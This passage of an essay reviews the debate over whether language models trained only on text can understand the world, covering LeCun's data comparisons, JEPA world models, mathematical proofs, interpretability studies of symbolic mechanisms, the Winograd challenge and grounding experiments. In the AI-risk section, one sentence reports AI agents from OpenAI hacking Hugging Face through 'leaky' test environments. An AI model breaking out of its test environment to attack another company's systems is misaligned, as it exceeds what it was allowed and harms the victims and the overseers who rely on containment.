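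Lake's yes was qualified. He and the psychologist Gregory Murphy had argued in print that word meanings must be grounded in perception and action, for machines as well as people. Chalmers also qualified his no. In his slides, Chalmers (2023), *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, he answered no for understanding in general and yes for some kinds of it, such as understanding redness. On whether current models understand, he answered "mu", a Zen term for declining to say yes or no. He thought they might behave as if they understood without having any experience of understanding, and that the rest of the dispute is about words.

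Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some nontrivial sense". 51% said yes and 49% said no. Mitchell and Krakauer quote Browning and LeCun's essay as an example of the sceptical side, but Browning and LeCun could have answered yes, since they credit language models with "some genuine understanding".

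LeCun also predicted at the debate that within five years, by March 2028, nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive models. These models generate output one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The prediction doesn't follow from the essay, because it is about how a model generates output, and a model trained on pictures can be autoregressive too. In October 2026, Nam (2026) still described the models behind everyday chatbots as working by predicting the next word, in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

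### Text against eyesight

LeCun has since put numbers to the argument. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), reported his figures from an interview in late November. A language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, the word-sized pieces into which engineers divide text, and that is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. Each token takes up about three bytes:

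- Text: 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100.
- A child's eyesight to the age of four: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes a second ≈ 115 terabytes.

A person would need thousands of years to read the text used to train a large language model, yet a four-year-old has already received as much data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that training on text will never be enough for human-level AI.

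The calculation does not support so strong a conclusion. The two totals are about equal, so if the quantity of data determined understanding, a language model should know roughly as much as a four-year-old. The difference has to lie in what the data contain, as the essay had already argued. Bytes are also a crude measure. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes of nearly the same picture, while 120 megabytes of text would fill many shelves of books. The figures do show that companies have almost run out of text and will have to look elsewhere for a large new supply of data.

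People blind from birth are a more serious problem for LeCun's argument. They miss all 115 terabytes of visual data and still grow up to understand the world as well as anyone else, so the volume of that data cannot be what makes human understanding possible. LeCun can answer that they still hear, touch things and move around. Chalmers makes a similar point about Helen Keller, whom people sometimes cite as proof that thought needs no senses. She lost her sight and hearing after birth and kept touch, taste and smell. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. The example of blind people therefore leaves open whether a human mind needs some contact with the world beyond words.

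### From more data to a different kind of prediction

LeCun was still scathing about language models in April 2026, when he told an audience that they "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But at an event in Seoul on 12 October, he conceded that predicting the next word works very well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that understanding language "turns out to be easy". Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* that he also contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training.

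This is hard to reconcile with knowledge that is only "skin-deep". A system that proves new theorems has learned more than the jargon of mathematics, one of the subjects that Chalmers thought a being without senses could master. LeCun's appeal to predictability explains little, since nobody could have predicted a new proof by reading the old ones. He gave a better explanation in his conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, which is that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a model can learn from whether its own attempts succeed. Such a model no longer learns from written language alone, and Browning and LeCun could say that their "never" doesn't apply to it. But it still has no senses, which makes it a difficult case for the rest of their argument.

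LeCun's emphasis has also changed. In the August essay, he and Browning objected to training on language alone, which made adding pictures and video the obvious remedy. In Seoul he said that current models capture the knowledge in text, images and video but still lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect. He now objects mainly to what the models predict. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun told Manyika that researchers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, and that "it doesn't work that well".

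LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which follows his 2022 plan of predicting only a summary of what comes next. One network, the encoder, turns the current frame x into a shorter summary s(x) and the next frame y into s(y). A second network estimates s(y) from s(x), and training shrinks the gap between the estimate and the actual s(y). LeCun compares such a summary to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. One danger is "collapse", in which the encoder gives every frame the same summary, so the prediction is always perfect but the system has learned nothing. For planning, the predictor also needs to account for an action.

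LeCun is building such world models at AMI Labs, the company he founded. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a Paris company that makes world models for industry. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. But he told Manyika he has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain.

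Browning has since taken a different direction, arguing in *Personhood and AI* (2023) that being a person depends on responding to norms and being accountable for one's actions, and that solving common-sense problems cleverly is not enough. The August essay touched on this when it listed empathy and tact among the skills a model can describe but lacks. The emphasis on accountability makes his case less dependent on the senses, since a camera might teach a model what red looks like but would not make it accountable to anyone.

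### The link to AI risk

Neither 2022 essay discusses whether AI could cause human extinction. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about it. He blamed recent incidents, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on "leaky" test environments, which is a point about security rather than language. Less than two weeks later, in Seoul, he linked the risk to the limits of current AI. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction because current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, only replays what people already know. Software is an important exception, since it is what hackers attack. The argument also covers only current systems, while LeCun is trying to build ones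 without these limits. For those, he argues that progress will be gradual and that proper safety standards will make AI safer to develop than jet aircraft.

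## What later systems and experiments show on both questions

Several of the failures that the two sides argued over in 2022 were specific enough to test again later. One was the pink beagle, an example of the difficulty Browning and LeCun had observed DALL-E having with requests for several objects with different properties. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser et al., 2024) reported scores on prompts that give two objects different colours. DALL-E 2 got 19% of them right, DALL-E 3 got 45%, and the paper's own best model got 60%. OpenAI credited much of DALL-E 3's improvement to more detailed captions in its training data. Better training reduced the problem, as Browning and LeCun had expected.

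Marcus had pointed to Minerva's trouble with four-digit multiplication, and that weakness lasted longer. Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. A year later Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, taught GPT-2 Small, a far smaller and older network, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no calculator. They first trained it to write out every intermediate step, then removed the steps a few at a time until it gave the answer directly. With standard training, the same network could not get beyond four digits. So networks can learn the skill Minerva lacked, but examples of correct answers were not enough to teach it, and even 99% accuracy falls short of the 100% expected from a rule.

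In the August essay, Browning and LeCun remarked that a model can explain long division without being able to do it. That is out of date, since models now write out their working and manage far harder mathematics. Their figure of "roughly a paragraph" for a model's memory is also out of date. By early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens, or about 700,000 words. They also wrote that a model would contradict itself, switch languages or accept a false account of the conversation without noticing. A longer memory makes it possible to avoid these errors, but does not ensure that a model will.

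### Proofs with and without tools

Mathematics is the hardest test of exact reasoning that networks have passed, but whether it is evidence for or against hybrids depends on the tools they had. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no internet, external tools or code. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former winners of the competition graded them. The network therefore did any symbol manipulation the problems required without a code interpreter.

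The 2026 results are much more impressive as mathematics but harder to classify. In August OpenAI announced ten new results, in fields from coding theory to group theory, found by an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and afterwards the model translated each one into Lean. Lean is a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it is symbolic software in the strictest sense. It certified the arguments after the model had found them.

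In October OpenAI gave another unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts the model generated, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

A process in which a network generates an idea and Lean later certifies the result is a hybrid by Marcus's definition. It is less clear whether the discovery itself is hybrid, because a model may also have run programs while it was searching. If it did, Marcus could claim part of the credit for symbols. The olympiad result is free of this doubt, so it is better evidence for Browning and LeCun, even though the problems were easier. However, a symbolic program may have graded the model's attempts during training.

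### Looking for variables inside a network

A correct proof does not show how a network produced it, or whether the network is "implementational" in Marcus's sense, meaning that some of its parts work as variables. Researchers have begun to look for such parts. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for them in Llama3-70B, an openly available language model from Meta.

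Their task was a written version of Marcus's experiment with infants. The model receives two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and has to finish a third. Given "cup dog cup" and "rain shoe rain", it should continue "lamp tree" with "lamp". The researchers picked the words at random, so knowing what they mean doesn't help. Llama3-70B got 95% right.

Yang and colleagues traced this ability to attention heads, components that look back from one word to earlier words and carry information forward. Three groups of heads work one after another:

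1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, register which earlier word the third word repeats. They mark it as an A if it repeats the first and as a B if it repeats the second.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the marks in the finished examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the late layers, find the word that fills that role in the unfinished example, here "lamp".

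The main evidence comes from transplanting activity between two runs of the model. "Cup dog cup" follows ABA and "dog cup cup" follows ABB. Both end in "cup", but "cup" is the A in the first and the B in the second. The researchers recorded a head's output at the final "cup" in the ABB run and pasted it into the ABA run. If that output stood only for the word "cup", the transplant should make no difference. In fact, for the heads in question, it pushed the model towards the answer that ABB would give. They measured the push as

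s = [f*(B) − f*(A)] − [f(B) − f(A)]

where f(A) and f(B) are the model's scores for the two possible answers, and the asterisk marks the run with the transplant. The higher s is, the more the head's output carries the role and not the word.

Yang and colleagues also disabled attention heads. Disabling the heads with the highest s scores quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of the heads to have the same effect.

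This result partly supports both sides. Nobody built the mechanism into the network, so symbol manipulation of this kind does not have to be built in. But the network succeeds by using something like variables, as Marcus had argued a successful network would. In June 2022 Browning and LeCun had answered "probably not" to the suggestion that the vectors inside deep learning systems should count as discrete symbols, which now looks too dismissive, at least for this task.

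The variables are not fully abstract, because the first two groups of heads also keep some trace of the particular word. This may be why models reason better about some subjects than others. People do too, so it hardly disqualifies the model as a reasoner, but it differs from algebra, where x behaves the same whatever it stands for. The task is also very simple, and the transplant scores come from 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

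A nativist could still suspect that the network's design supplied the symbols. Llama is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and transformers have a built-in mechanism for comparing words, called attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small networks from scratch on the same patterns. They removed the suspect features one at a time, and then attention altogether. A plain network without attention still learned to represent the roles A and B. When the researchers swapped its internal representations of the two roles, it gave the opposite rule's answer every time in all five training runs. However, it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

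The same paper contains a result that supports Marcus. In one set of experiments, half the words appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. The networks scored almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind, but swapping the marks now had almost no effect, because the networks had learned which words go where, not the rule. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 words failed. Marcus's network, which could copy only even numbers, had failed in much the same way after equally narrow training.

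Broader training data fixed the problem. Networks with a vocabulary of 10,000 words handled the reversal correctly, and at 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised the success rate of the swap from 5% to 95%. Some of the networks with small vocabularies also developed the symbolic mechanism when training continued long after they had begun to score well. Marcus was right that a network can score well without having learned a rule, but if he thought such networks could never learn one, he was wrong.

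Li and Webb also tested a miniature version of the beagle problem. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", so it must track which property belongs to whom. Both kinds of network learned to give each person and their property a shared internal tag. These are toy tasks, however, and the small transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama and applied the rule differently.

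### The fall of the Winograd challenge

On the second essay's question, one of the most instructive results came before the essay. Browning and LeCun mention tests that only a machine "thinking in the full-bodied sense" was supposed to pass. The phrase comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. It consists of pairs of sentences such as these:

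- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't settle which object "it" refers to, so a reader apparently has to know how objects fit into containers. A system that guesses will be right half the time. By 2019 several language models scored above 90% after extra training on similar sentences.

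Marcus and LeCun largely agreed about what the machines had achieved. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2023) accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that they had acquired common sense. They drew a lesson about surrogate tasks, which researchers use as stand-ins for an ability they cannot measure directly. In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) agreed that the winning systems lacked common sense but drew a more sweeping conclusion. They argued that the test had seemed good only to people who thought of knowledge as a store of sentences. In their view, working out what "it" refers to is a linguistic skill, and no purely linguistic test is likely to reveal much about common sense.

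The first reading allows for a better test. The second is consistent with the August essay, but it makes the essay's claim nearly impossible to refute, because a model trained only on text can show what it knows only in text. In 2022 Browning and LeCun had also used verbal failures, such as bad advice and botched division, as evidence of shallow understanding. If those failures counted against the models, later successes on the same tasks have to count in their favour.

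### Colour, space and movement

Researchers have also tested the claim by asking whether text-trained models organise the world as the senses do. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the distances between colour words inside language models with the distances between the colours as people see them. The two matched significantly better than chance, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, drew small grids in text and showed GPT-3 a few examples of what "left" meant there. GPT-3 could then often use "right" correctly, although the examples had not covered it, but smaller models struggled.

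Both results suggest that text preserves much of the structure of colour and space, and that a large model needs only a few examples to attach its words to a new setting. They count against the idea that the models' knowledge "begins and ends with more words". They don't show whether a model knows what red looks like, and Chalmers had conceded that a being without senses would lack that knowledge.

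The best evidence for Browning and LeCun came in 2025, when Xu and colleagues published *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* in Nature Human Behaviour. They compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings measured qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models' ratings matched people's best on the first kind, less well on the senses, and least well on movement.

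The August essay's remarks about surfing would lead one to expect that order. The order also fits Chalmers's more limited view, since the gap is largest where he had already granted that the senses and the body matter. The study does not support the claim that a model's understanding is shallow on every subject.

### A small text model and a vision model

LeCun has since co-written a paper on what models can learn from text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, dated 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun compared text models with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images. Their main test uses 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the ten others that DINOv2 places nearest to it and the ten captions that a text model places nearest to its caption, then count how many of those captions belong to the ten pictures. Chance would give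 about 0.1 matches out of ten.

| Text model | Matches out of ten |
|---|---|
| Small JEPA, 109 million parameters | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion parameters | 1.54 |
| Same small network and texts, trained to predict the next word | 1.11 |

The small model never processed an image and was trained on about 116 billion tokens, less than a hundredth as many as the large language models. The difference is in the training goal. In next-word prediction, the text so far and its continuation share an author's style as well as a subject. The JEPA learns to give similar internal summaries to different descriptions of the same picture. Captions such as "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea" differ in wording and have mainly the scene in common.

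Balestriero and LeCun took those descriptions from the texts attached to 940 million web images. Each image had its original alt-text, the short description that web pages supply for people who cannot see the picture, plus two captions that a machine had generated from the image. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the machine's captions with a paraphrase produced from the alt-text alone, and the score fell from 1.07 matches to 0.60. Much of the visual information had evidently reached the text model through a system that processed images. The method also required knowing which texts belonged to the same picture, and ordinary writing is not sorted that way.

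The paper is still evidence that next-word prediction causes some of the limits blamed on text. The comparison between the two small networks is fair, because they were trained on identical texts. The JEPA also did better with captions written by people. With a collection of photographs that had five human captions each, it scored 2.32 matches on a separate test set of 1,000 pictures, against 1.22 for next-word prediction. The people who wrote the captions had seen the photographs, but people have also seen the things they describe in most writing.

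This result casts doubt on the August essay's verdict on language. If a better objective can extract more visual structure from the same sentences, the sentences contained more than the language models had used. Even Qwen2.5, which was trained to predict words, scored about fifteen times chance. But 1.84 matches out of ten is far from agreement, and matching DINOv2 on which scenes are alike is not the same as understanding them, since the small model cannot predict what would happen if the dog ran into the sea.

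### Why multimodal models cannot settle it

The leading models of 2026 train on images as well as text, but they still make basic mistakes about what an image shows. *HumanSightBench* (2026) focuses on such mistakes, with 2,876 questions that people find easy, on skills that include reading text in pictures, counting and following objects. Multimodal models show consistent weaknesses on these questions. Many other visual tests mix perception with language and prior knowledge, so a model can sometimes get partway to an answer from the wording of the question.

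These errors are evidence against the idea that engineers need only add pictures, which is one way to read the August essay. They fit better with LeCun's later view that the way models learn from images is also at fault. But they don't bear directly on the claim about text. When a multimodal model miscounts the chairs in a photograph, the fault may lie in the part that processes the image, and a text-only model could not have processed the photograph at all.

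Successes are no easier to interpret, because a multimodal model that reasons well about boxes and playpens may have learned about them from photographs, text or both. Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training agreed better with people on visual ratings, but they were comparing systems such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ in much more than whether they were trained on images. A clean test would need two models of the same size, with the same text and later training, only one of which had also learned from images. The text-only version of GPT-4 that Chalmers cited comes closer, but the examinations it took mostly test knowledge that people put into words.

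Even that experiment is becoming harder to run. The machine-written captions in Balestriero and LeCun's data are text, but they contain information that a vision system extracted from pixels. As models trained on images produce more of the writing on the web, a new model can train only on text and still learn information that another model extracted from images.
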